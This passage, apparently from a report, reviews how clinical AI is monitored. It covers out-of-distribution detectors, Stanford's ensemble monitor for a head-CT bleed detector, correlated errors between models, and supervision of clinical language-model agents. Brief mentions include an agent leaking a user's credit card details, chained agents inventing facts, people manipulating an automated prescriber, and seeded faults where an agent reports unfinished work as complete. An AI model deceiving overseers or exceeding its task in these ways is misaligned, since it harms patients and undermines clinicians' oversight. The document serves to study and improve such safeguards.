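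A classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the image shows something it wasn't trained on, such as a knee. They also depend only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 4 and 1 give the same 95% as scores of 10 and 7. The energy score, another confidence measure, also reflects the size of the scores. It is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is about 4 for the first pair and 10 for the second. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* applies an energy score to heart tracings to detect diseases absent from the training data.

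Both measures work only if the model is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and it often isn't. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that a tumour type missing from the training data may receive a high-confidence prediction. *OpenMIBOOD* reports that a network for identifying surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments operating on pigs. A low-confidence alarm would have passed a larger share of the unfamiliar images than of the familiar ones.

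### What each screen needs from the supplier

Commercial products are usually closed, so a hospital receives the answer and perhaps a score but cannot inspect the network. This limits which screens the hospital can build itself.

| Screen | What it needs | Possible with a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| File and metadata rules | The file and the product's stated domain | Yes |
| Image-quality checks | The image, and tests of how quality affects accuracy | Yes |
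| Distance, with a separate network | Reference cases and a network to compute features | Yes |
| Distance, with the primary model's features | The model's internal values | Only if the supplier builds it or opens the model |
| Reconstruction error | Reference cases to train an autoencoder | Yes |
| Confidence | The model's probabilities or raw scores | Only if the product exports them |

If the supplier does not release its development data, the hospital has to use its own past images as reference cases. The detector then measures how much a new image differs from those past images, rather than from the data used to develop the product. If the product has never worked well on images from the hospital's portable X-ray machine, the detector would still pass them all, because the reference cases would include images from that machine.

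### FDA's 2024 framework

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists detecting unfamiliar inputs among its research projects. In 2024, scientists at FDA and two universities published a distance detector that works without access to the primary model. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), combines the detector with a quality-control method from factories. A factory charts a measurement over time, sets limits three standard deviations above and below its average, and investigates any point outside them.

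For chest X-rays, the researchers used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a network to separate healthy images from abnormal ones, then averaged its features into a single reference list. The detector measured the cosine similarity between each new image and that list, and flagged the image if the result fell outside the three-standard-deviation limits. A separate detector checked whether CT slices were in the usual horizontal plane.

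| Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images caught | Familiar images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays sent as chest X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays replaced by children's | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |
| CT slices in the wrong plane | 98.5% | 11.6% |

The CT detector had an advantage because it trained on examples of the wrong slices. A fixed limit should flag about the same share of familiar images whatever the unfamiliar ones are, so the rise from 0.9% to 17.4% in the last column suggests that the settings or the familiar images differed between the chest X-ray tests.

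At these rates, the detector would be a poor way to identify children's X-rays. If a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day and one is a child's, the detector would usually flag that one along with about 15 adult X-rays. A rule based on the recorded date of birth would flag only the child's X-ray, provided the date is correct.

The choice of features mattered as much as the formula. When the researchers took features from an autoencoder instead, the detector still caught 91% of the images that weren't chest X-rays, but only 1.4% of the CT slices in the wrong plane. They measured distances between the autoencoder's codes, so this result does not show how well reconstruction error would work.

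They also simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the first month, up to 1% of the images were unfamiliar. In the second, the share was 2% to 4% for chest X-rays and 3% to 5% for CT. A few strange images barely change a day's average, so the researchers added a running total called CUSUM:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Each day, CUSUM takes that day's average, xᵢ, subtracts the expected average, μ₀, and a small allowance, k, and adds the result to a running total. This total tracks increases, and a second one tracks decreases in the same way. Chance variation mostly cancels out, while a lasting change accumulates until one of the totals passes an alarm limit.

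CUSUM detected the change in chest X-rays on the day it began and the change in CT slices two days after it began. The daily CT average first crossed its own limit on day 34 and stayed just inside that limit on most later days. With children's X-rays, CUSUM raised an alarm within a day of the change but had also raised false alarms before it. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the oldest children, aged up to 18, have chests much like adults'. All these changes were sudden and in public data, which makes them easier to detect than a gradual change in a working hospital.

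### Obvious and subtle shifts

Later tests compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

Researchers also distinguish "near" from "far" shifts, though their definitions differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a disease withheld from the training data as near and a different type of image as far. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests a detector that estimates how probable each image is, and reports an average AUROC of 90% on near shifts and 100% on far ones in a collection of small medical images.

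*OpenMIBOOD* reports less consistent results. Its near shifts include other cancers and species on tissue slides, other operations in surgical video, and strokes or tumours on brain scans. Its far shifts include cervical cells, eye surgery and heart scans. The table gives the AUROC for near shifts first, then for far shifts.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
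| Distance, features from many layers of the network | 91.8% / 100% | 97.1% / 98.5% | 99.5% / 100% |
| Distance, features from near the network's output | 63.2% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 51.5% | 96.2% / 100% |
| Highest softmax probability | 55.9% / 80.9% | 50.2% / 32.5% | 53.5% / 78.5% |

The confidence detector did little better than chance on near shifts. The second distance detector did worse on bowel polyps and eye surgery than on operations similar to those in its training data, so a detector can also miss a shift that is obvious to a person.

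The results in the top row are probably too good. That detector uses unfamiliar examples to weight the layers, which a hospital may not have, and *OpenMIBOOD* calls the detector's scores potentially misleading. It also recognises a new scanner far better than a new disease. It separated slides almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all changed, but its performance fell sharply when only the cell type changed. A new disease photographed on the usual scanner would be the second kind of change.

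Some of these misses come from the features themselves. A network trained to identify instruments doesn't need information about background smoke, so its later layers barely record it, and a distance computed from those layers barely changes when smoke appears. Halimi and colleagues similarly argue that training makes an X-ray network ignore differences between machines, even though those differences may cause its errors. Features from earlier layers, or from a separate network, retain more of this information.

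Chapagai and colleagues show how much a subtle shift in inputs can degrade performance. They trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them on further NIH images and on images from Stanford and Hanoi, with each network making 303,768 decisions. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8%. The network still ranked patients fairly well, but the threshold set on NIH images did not suit the Stanford images. The images were ordinary frontal chest X-rays, so a check on body part and view would have passed them.

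They then tested whether confidence could identify wrong answers rather than unfamiliar images. They measured confidence as the gap between the network's score and its threshold. For findings that the networks reported, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 61% and 69%. For findings that one network missed, the range was 70% to 84%, because many misses had scores just below the threshold. An autonomous product that reports normal images needs protection against those misses. A supplier that exports only "normal" or "abnormal" therefore withholds a score that could help identify them, even though confidence is poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

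Some suppliers offer heat maps as a further safeguard, marking the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Adding a heat-map measure to the confidence detector never raised the AUROC by more than about one percentage point, and it made the detector worse for one network in Hanoi.

*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) proposes another signal for errors on ordinary-looking images. The method alters the image slightly and measures how much the answer changes, since a confident answer may still be unstable. Chapagai and colleagues tried a related check, which did about as well as the confidence gap for one network at Stanford and was no better elsewhere. Neither method helps with a nodule that leaves the network's score low and steady, because the network then behaves just as it does when it correctly reports "normal".

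### Patient records and vital signs

Detectors for patient records face the same problems but have been studied less. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) notes that many methods had failed on tabular medical data, and recommends testing them on patient groups withheld from the training data. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) used two databases of intensive care patients to build a public benchmark for comparing detectors.

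In the Dutch study, Dam and colleagues used blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements from real records to predict whether patients would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. They trained an autoencoder on the same kind of data and compared its reconstruction error with the accuracy of the predictions. All the models did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest reconstruction errors. Below that level, reconstruction error was less informative, and models brought in from other hospitals performed about equally well across most of its range.

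Cardiac surgery patients caused much of the difference between hospitals. One of the three hospitals does no cardiac surgery. When its autoencoder and a second hospital's autoencoder both scored the second hospital's patients, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.48. Without the cardiac surgery patients, the correlation rose to 0.87.

Predictions could also be poor for familiar types of patients. The second hospital treats many cardiac surgery patients, yet its model predicted an 8.5% risk for such patients at the third hospital, where the true rate was 2.2%. Because these patients were familiar as a group, a screen for unusual inputs might well have passed them.

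A single strange value is also harder to detect in a long record. For 50 unrelated measurements, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, D² is the sum of 50 squares. It averages 50 among familiar patients and exceeds 76 in 1% of them. If one measurement is four standard deviations from its average and the rest are typical, D² is about 65, so the patient passes. A range check on that measurement would catch the strange value.

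Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, reduce the dilution by ignoring measurements that do not affect the prediction. Their method trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and keeps the variables that change the predicted outcome. It then finds training patients whom the trees treat similarly to the new patient and averages the distance to them using only those variables. If only five of the 50 measurements matter and the strange value is among them, D² in the simple example is about 20, above the 1% limit of 15.

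This also prevents alarms about harmless oddities in the other 45. Lu and Ishwaran report especially good results on subtle shifts in a few variables, but acknowledge that no detector of this kind can find pure concept shift, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Valid patients whom a screen flags

A blood pressure of 140/60 is common in older people with stiff arteries. If the familiar patients in the earlier example were mostly young, the detector would flag many older people even though their readings are correct and the AI's predictions for them may be correct too.

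Images can produce the same effect. In 38% of the NIH chest X-rays, the beam passed from front to back, a view that hospitals mainly use for patients too ill to stand. The Hanoi collection contains no such images, so a detector built on it might repeatedly flag very ill patients because of how they were positioned for the X-ray. In the fetal ultrasound study, the monitors that best detected images from other hospitals flagged, among others, women examined on older machines in Africa.

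An overall flag rate can hide such differences. Suppose a detector flags 1% of all patients, and 5% of patients belong to a group that was rare in the reference data. If it flags 0.5% of the majority, it must flag 10.5% of the smaller group, which is 21 times the rate. In a radiology department, flagged patients might wait longer for a report. In a primary care clinic with no specialist, they might have to travel for another appointment, while patients who aren't flagged get an answer immediately.

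The primary model may actually be less accurate for the smaller group, so hospitals shouldn't aim for equal flag rates. Raising the limit for that group would remove both the delay and the protection. A hospital should record flag rates by age, sex, ethnic group and machine, and have experts check a sample of the flagged cases in any group with a high rate. If the primary model proves accurate for those patients, the hospital can add their cases to the reference data. Otherwise, a clinician should continue to read their cases.

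## Checking each output against other models

An input screen is unlikely to catch a wrong answer on an ordinary image, as with the nodule behind the rib. An output check gives the same image to another model and compares the two answers. It needs no label and can finish before the report goes out.

### Why disagreement signals error

When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. A monitor that raises an alarm at every disagreement therefore catches all the primary model's errors except shared errors, where both models are wrong.

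Suppose the primary model is wrong on a share e₁ of cases, the second model on a share e₂, and both on a share s. Then:

Disagreement rate = (e₁ − s) + (e₂ − s)

The first bracket is the errors caught and the second is the false alarms. If each model is wrong on 5% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, they disagree on 8%. Half of those alarms are false, and the monitor misses one error in five. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%), and the monitor would miss one error in 20.

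Similar models tend to share far more errors than that. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two networks of the same design, trained separately, disagree on new images about as often as each of them is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two networks disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so each would catch only about half of the other's errors. The tests used photographs in ten categories, where the same reasoning implies that the networks share about half of their errors or more.

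The equality also suggests that counting disagreements could estimate a model's error rate without labels. But *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the theory behind this estimate can fail as disagreement rises, which is when a hospital would most want the estimate. Checking whether the theory still holds on new data requires labels. A rise in disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably show how many answers are wrong.

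### How much access each check needs

The simplest output check uses the primary model's own confidence, after calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. An engineer needs the model's scores and a set of labelled cases to calibrate it, and the calibration can fail when prevalence changes. Suppose a score correctly means a 50% chance of a brain bleed in a group where 41% of patients have one. In a group where 5% do, the same score means a chance of about 7%, even if the bleeds look the same in both groups.

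*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) tested a built-in confidence score on 2,960 head CT scans from a German hospital. The score came from a Siemens Healthineers prototype and combined a calibrated probability with a measure of the model's internal uncertainty. The prototype missed 20 of 314 bleeds. Sending every scan with a confidence below 60% to a radiologist would have added 73 scans to the workload and still left 16 bleeds undetected (elsewhere the paper reports only three fewer missed bleeds, which would leave 17). Most of the missed bleeds were therefore on scans where the prototype's confidence was 60% or higher.

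A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Their outputs usually agree when the training data clearly support one answer, and tend to differ when the data leave the answer uncertain. Building an ensemble requires the supplier's training data and network design, so in practice only the supplier can do it. The networks also learn from the same examples, so they are likely to share errors.

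An independent second model needs only the image and the primary model's final answer, so a hospital can run one beside a closed product. However, someone has to train or buy a second model that does the same job.

### Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model

The fullest test of this approach comes from Stanford University's radiology department. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), built to check a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull. The detector outputs "bleed" or "no bleed" and marks suspicious scan slices. The FDA had cleared it, but its design and training data are secret.

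EMM consists of five neural networks of different designs, all trained on the same public collection of 18,370 head CT studies. Each network analyzes the scan separately, and EMM converts the number that agree with the detector into a confidence level for the radiologist.

| Networks that agree | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
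| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

Only "decreased confidence" works as a warning. It is triggered when at least three of the five networks disagree with the detector's report of a bleed, or when all five disagree with its report of no bleed. As a result, no warning appears if only four networks find a bleed that the detector missed.

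The researchers chose these thresholds with radiologists after seeing how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. They do not describe testing the thresholds on a separate set of scans, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new scans.

The test of EMM used 2,919 CT studies from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. "Some disagree" in the table below means at least one of the five networks gave a different answer from the detector.

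| Detector's output | Right, all agree | Right, some disagree | Wrong, some disagree | Wrong, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No bleed | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |
| Total | 1,479 | 848 | 454 | 138 |

Disagreement was a useful sign of error. The detector was wrong on 35% of the scans with any disagreement (454 of 1,302), compared with 8.5% of those with none (138 of 1,617).

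The paper stresses that EMM failed along with the detector in only 4% of cases. The exact figure is 4.7%, and it is a share of all scans, including those the detector got right, where there was no error to catch. The detector made 592 errors, and on 138 of them, or 23%, all five networks agreed with the wrong answer. In those cases, EMM would have signaled higher confidence to the radiologist. Most of these cases involved extremely faint bleeds, or features such as calcium deposits that look like blood.

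Independent errors would almost never produce this many shared misses. If five networks each missed 20% of bleeds independently, all five would miss about three bleeds in 10,000. In the Stanford data, all five missed 117 of the 532 bleeds that the detector missed (22%).

Those 532 misses are 40% of all the bleeds in the sample, so the detector's sensitivity was about 60%. That is low compared with the pooled sensitivity of 94.5% reported in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies. A better detector would make fewer errors, but they would probably be harder to catch, so EMM may not catch the same share of them.

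### Gains and false alarms at three prevalences

Bleeds were far more common in the Stanford sample than in most hospital departments, so the researchers resampled it to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist who received a warning would always find the right answer. The "gain" is the relative rise in the accuracy of the detector's positive or negative outputs after the radiologist's review.

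| Prevalence | "Bleed": gain | "Bleed": false alarms | "No bleed": gain | "No bleed": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

These figures come from the May 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version that October, and accounts of it repeat the main results. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports a gain of up to 38.57% for positive outputs, with false alarms below 1%. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* gives the same 4% for undetected errors.

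The accounts differ from the preprint on negative outputs. The preprint states that false alarms "did not exceed" the gains at 15% and 5% prevalence. Its own numbers contradict this at 5%, where false alarms (1.4%) are more than three times the gain (0.41%). At 15%, the two are nearly equal. Stanford Medicine's summary fits these numbers better, concluding that unnecessary reviews outweigh the gains at the lower prevalences.

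Both accounts also describe 30% as typical of emergency departments, as the preprint does in its results. But the preprint's methods section reports that among 8,935 Stanford studies, the prevalence was 35% for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and only 6.5% in the emergency unit. The lower figure seems more plausible for emergency care. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) found a prevalence of 4.5% in 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital. An emergency department that expects the benefits reported at 30% prevalence may get those reported at 5%.

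### What this means for software that clears normal scans

EMM's largest gain, 38%, was on scans where the software reports a bleed. These outputs matter least for autonomous clearing because a radiologist still reads every such scan, so the gain reduces the radiologist's doubt but protects few patients. The risk comes from the negative outputs, where the gain was 0.41%.

That percentage is small partly because, at 5% prevalence, about 98% of the detector's negative outputs are already right, so even a perfect monitor could raise their accuracy by only about 2%. The share of missed bleeds that the warnings caught is more informative. At 30% prevalence, the detector's negative outputs were about 84.7% accurate, and a 3.4% relative gain raises that to 87.6%. The error rate falls from 15.3% to 12.4%, a reduction of about a fifth. The figures at the other prevalences give almost the same share.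 In the original sample, a fifth is roughly 100 of the 532 missed bleeds. At least one network disagreed with the detector on 415 of the 532, so EMM gave no warning on about 300 bleeds despite a sign of the error.

The table below applies these rates to 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence in a hypothetical hospital where the detector clears scans on its own. Stanford did not test it that way. The second row uses EMM's own thresholds, and in the third, a scan goes to a radiologist if any network disagrees. It is unclear whether the preprint's false-alarm rate is a share of all scans or only of negative outputs. The figures fit the first reading better, so the second row is calculated that way.

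| Rule for "no bleed" outputs | Scans cleared unread | Bleeds among them | Extra scans to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9,350 | 200 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Warning if all five disagree | 9,170 | 165 (1.8%) | 180 |
| Warning if any disagrees | 5,060 | 45 (0.9%) | 4,290 |

With EMM's thresholds, about 140 of the 180 extra reads would be false alarms and the rest would find a bleed. Comparing 1.4% with 0.41% gives an unnecessary read the same weight as a missed bleed, and few patients would accept that. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, cite an average of eight and a half minutes to read a normal head CT. At that speed, it looks worthwhile to spend about 20 hours of a radiologist's time on false alarms in order to find nearly 40 bleeds that the detector had missed.

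The stronger objection is that 165 bleeds would still be reported as normal. The strict rule cuts this to 45, but it sends nearly half of the cleared scans back to radiologists, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. Even then, about one in 110 of the scans still cleared would contain a bleed. No threshold on EMM's five answers can do better, because there is no disagreement on those 45 scans.

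At lower prevalence, there are more false alarms for each missed bleed caught. Missed bleeds become rarer, but the number of correct negative outputs hardly changes, so the number of false alarms stays about the same. At 1% prevalence, EMM's thresholds would produce about 20 false alarms for every missed bleed caught, compared with about four at 5%.

### Reducing shared errors

Hard cases are a common cause of shared errors. In the Stockholm study, Järlevi and colleagues ran three commercial bleed detectors on the same scans and compared the detectors with the hospital's radiologists. The first radiologist to read each scan missed 24 of the 176 known bleeds.

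| Detector | Share of all bleeds found | Share found of those the first radiologist missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-A | 61% | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| AI-B | 64% | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Aidoc | 90% | 17 of 24 (71%) |

If the detectors' errors were independent of the radiologist's, the two columns would be about the same. The counts are small, but for AI-A and AI-B the gap is too large to be mainly due to chance. Faint bleeds are hard for both people and software to detect, so a detector's overall sensitivity exaggerates its value as a second reader.

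The Moscow study by Khoruzhaya and colleagues seems to show the opposite, but the evidence is weak. Among 1,101 bleeds, the AI missed 45 and the radiologists missed 12, and none were missed by both. The paper calls this complete complementarity. However, independent errors would overlap in only about half a case on average (45 × 12 / 1,101), so finding no overlap does little to show anything better than independence. The radiologists could also see the AI's output while they worked, which would have helped them avoid some errors but makes them unusual second readers.

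A study that counts shared errors can also miss some of them. In Stockholm, both radiologists and all three detectors called 3,517 scans negative, and the researchers accepted those answers without reviewing the images again, so a bleed that all five missed would count as five correct answers.

The two products' false positives overlapped less than their missed bleeds did. Of AI-A's 110 false marks, 85 were on the membrane between the halves of the brain or on nearby blood channels. Only 7 of AI-B's 98 were in those places, and 23 were in the brain tissue. A second product from another company may therefore be better at correcting false "bleed" outputs than at finding missed bleeds. The EMM results show the same pattern.

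One remedy is to train the monitor on different data from the detector. Fang and colleagues could not be sure they had done this, because they did not know whether the detector's developer had used the same public collection. In a second experiment, they monitored an open-source detector that they had retrained on half of the collection, keeping the other half for EMM. The results were similar, though both halves came from the same source and probably had similar gaps.

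Using a different network design may help less than expected. EMM already mixes two families of design. Research on language models also suggests this, although it may not transfer to image detectors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base design, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models improve, and suggests that even an unusual design may not be enough to prevent this. In medicine, *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven image-and-text systems on 32 difficult real cases, and all seven failed on the same 11.

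Fang and colleagues propose training EMM on artificial scans with faint bleeds and with features that mimic blood. This targets the errors they found, but they have not tested it. Another approach is to give the monitor information that the primary model lacks, such as an earlier scan or a referral that mentions a sudden severe headache.

A buyer should ask how many of the primary model's known errors the second model catches, because a weak second model may add little to a strong primary one. In Stockholm, AI-A missed 68 bleeds and Aidoc missed 17. As the second model, Aidoc would have caught at least 51 of AI-A's misses, even if all 17 of its own were among them. AI-A could have caught anywhere from none to all of Aidoc's 17 misses, and the number can't be determined from AI-A's overall sensitivity of 61%.

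### The cost of a second model

EMM's networks needed labelled scans, and each new use, such as lung nodules or fractures, would need its own labelled set. In the preprint, the benefit of more training data began to level off at around 10,000 studies. According to Carey's account of the journal version, performance was near-optimal with 4,592 studies, a quarter of the collection. Performance generally improved with more networks, up to four or five.

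At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 studies did as well as or better than larger ones trained on the full set. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training data, in which 41% of the scans showed a bleed. A hospital that sees few bleeds might get a better monitor from a smaller, cheaper model, but it would have to test this on its own scans.

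The team trained EMM on one server with four graphics processors, which is modest by the standards of current AI. But EMM has to process every scan five more times, and someone has to maintain its networks and retrain them as scanners and patients change. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) calls the cost of using several image models to check a bleed detector "prohibitive". It instead uses language models to compare the detector's output with the radiologist's report. That isn't possible under high autonomy, because there is no radiologist's report.

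### Differences between patient groups

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), reports that how well EMM worked differed by gender, age and race, but does not say by how much. It suggests that this was because some groups were too rare in the training data or because the training and test patients differed. The brief also urges policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring.

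In a smaller set of 281 scans from the preprint, the researchers examined which features predicted full agreement between EMM and the detector. In scans with a bleed, the volume of blood was the strongest predictor. In scans without one, the strongest predictors were brain volume, the patient's age and the rotation of the image. This suggests that some age groups would receive more warnings than others even when the detector is right. The result is tentative because only 71 of the scans had no bleed, and the researchers had picked 43 of those because they contained features that resemble blood.

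A hospital that records warning rates by group would notice this, but the reverse is harder to find. If the detector and EMM both tend to miss small bleeds in one group, they will agree more often on that group's scans, and its warning rate will be low. If the hospital tracks only warnings, the software would appear to work best for these patients.

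## Supervising clinical agents built on language models

The checks described so far suit software that receives one image or record and returns one answer. A clinical agent built on a language model talks with the patient, uses software tools to look up records or drug interactions, and proposes an action such as a new dose.

The range of inputs to such an agent has no clear limit. A hospital can restrict an X-ray product to frontal chest images, but patients describe the same symptom in countless ways, and most odd messages are harmless. A dangerous message may also look familiar. A man who writes "bit of heartburn since lunch, can I renew my tablets?" could be having a heart attack. Some users may also try to trick the agent. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* mentions the concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate an automated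 prescriber.

Errors can also build up over several steps. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one conversation in ten contains a mistake. In practice, one mistake often causes the next. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical systems of linked agents, which found that agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when working in a chain, because early errors led later agents to invent facts.

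A monitor that checks only an agent's final answer can miss harm the agent caused before giving it. The same paper describes a web-agent test that gave the same score, zero, to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

Agents also have no single score to track. An image classifier produces a probability, but an agent produces text and actions, and one prescription renewal can combine the right drug with the wrong quantity and misleading advice. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a review in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness, 53% covered safety and governance, and only 5% tracked behaviour over time. In their own interviews with 20 US developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025, they found that healthcare agents worked under near-total human oversight, regardless of how they were marketed.

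### ADVOCATE: an agent and a separate supervisor

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding both clinical agents and a monitor for them through ADVOCATE, a four-year programme with a budget of $62.7 million. It has awarded contracts and committed up to $33.7 million of that budget in the first year. The agents are meant to support people with heart failure between appointments, day and night. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and heart failure patients often need repeated dose adjustments. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the agents should be able to change appointments, medications, diet and exercise on their own.

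| Role | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health | A voice agent built on a clinical decision engine, which chooses the most useful diagnostic questions for each patient |
| Patient-facing agent | Tempus AI | An extension of its Olivia health app, with deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| Patient-facing agent | Updoc | A conversational agent whose every proposed action must pass rules that clinicians wrote |
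| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | A monitor that detects unsafe recommendations and out-of-distribution behaviour in real time |
| Use in health systems | Duke University | Tests across five health systems and rural sites, on two brands of record software |
| Use in health systems | Kaiser Permanente | Silent running and randomised trials, across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |
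| Independent evaluation | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | An assessment of technical performance and clinical outcomes |

The teams building the patient-facing agents must submit a package for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contract award. FDA may decide after that deadline or refuse authorisation. ARPA-H states no such deadline for the supervisory agent, although it presents that agent as assurance FDA, hospitals and patients can trust.

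All of this is still a plan. ARPA-H's programme page listed no results in November 2026, and its estimate of $28 billion in annual savings assumes the programme succeeds.

The monitor has some independence because Stanford is not building any of the agents it will supervise. But ARPA-H also expects the teams to develop safety benchmarks and evaluation protocols together. If they all overlook the same danger, the agents and the monitor could both pass the benchmarks despite it. This makes the outside evaluation by Johns Hopkins more valuable, if it includes cases the other teams did not choose.

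### One medication change through Stanford's three stages

Stanford plans to check agents with an outlier filter, then with rules, then with an auditing agent that researches the case in depth. Each stage uses more computation than the one before. ARPA-H has published only this outline, so the details below are invented.

A 70-year-old woman with heart failure talks to her agent every few days. The agent proposes that she start spironolactone at 25 mg a day. The drug helps many people with heart failure, but it raises potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Her last test, three weeks ago, showed a normal potassium level of 4.6 mmol/L. Since then, she has told the agent that she now cooks with a low-sodium salt, which often contains potassium in place of sodium, and the agent praised her for the change.

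The outlier filter compares the proposal with thousands of earlier ones. The proposal passes because the drug and starting dose are common and the patient is typical. A mistaken dose of 250 mg would have stood out.

The rules then require a potassium of 5.0 or less, adequate kidney function and no other drug on her list that raises potassium. She meets all three conditions. The salt is a food, so it is not on her drug list.

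The auditing agent reads the conversation and the patient's record, then checks each claim that supports the proposal. It confirms that her potassium was normal but flags that the test was done before she switched salts. It rejects the claim that she has no other source of potassium, quoting her message about cooking. The system puts the prescription on hold, and a nurse orders a new blood test.

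Stanford plans to have the auditor explain each claim in a form people can inspect. The nurse could then check two sentences instead of rereading weeks of conversation. A persuasive explanation can still be wrong, so the quotation from the patient is better evidence than the auditor's confidence.

Whether the auditor catches this proposal depends on how cases reach the third stage, which ARPA-H's outline leaves open. If the auditor examines only cases that an earlier stage has flagged, the proposal won't reach it, because it looked ordinary and broke no rule. Auditing every case would make the hospital pay for its most expensive check even when an agent only moves an appointment. A sensible compromise would be to send the auditor every change to a high-risk drug and a random sample of everything else.

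### Fixed rules for each action

Fixed rules are the easiest of these checks to test, because the same input always gives the same verdict. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based checker built at Duke University for agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. The agent can only propose an action. A separate program compares the proposal with a frozen copy of the patient's data and with the hospital's written rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or sends it to a person.

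The program works through five gates in order:

1. Does the agent have permission to take this action and use these data?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Does the action meet the hospital's prerequisites and avoid its prohibitions?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which person is responsible for it?

Vague clinical terms need measurable definitions. Unstable circulation, for example, might be defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the information exists only in free text, a separate tool extracts it and reports a confidence level. Low confidence leads to revision or human review, but misreadings reported with high confidence would still get through.

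To test the checker, Wu and colleagues made five faulty versions of each of 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 on real hospital records. One version lacked a prerequisite, one cited an invented policy, one skipped a checkpoint, one used outdated patient data and one reported unfinished work as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the right check reacted to the faulty version and not to the original. The checker caught 91.1% of the faults in the proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% in those based on real records.

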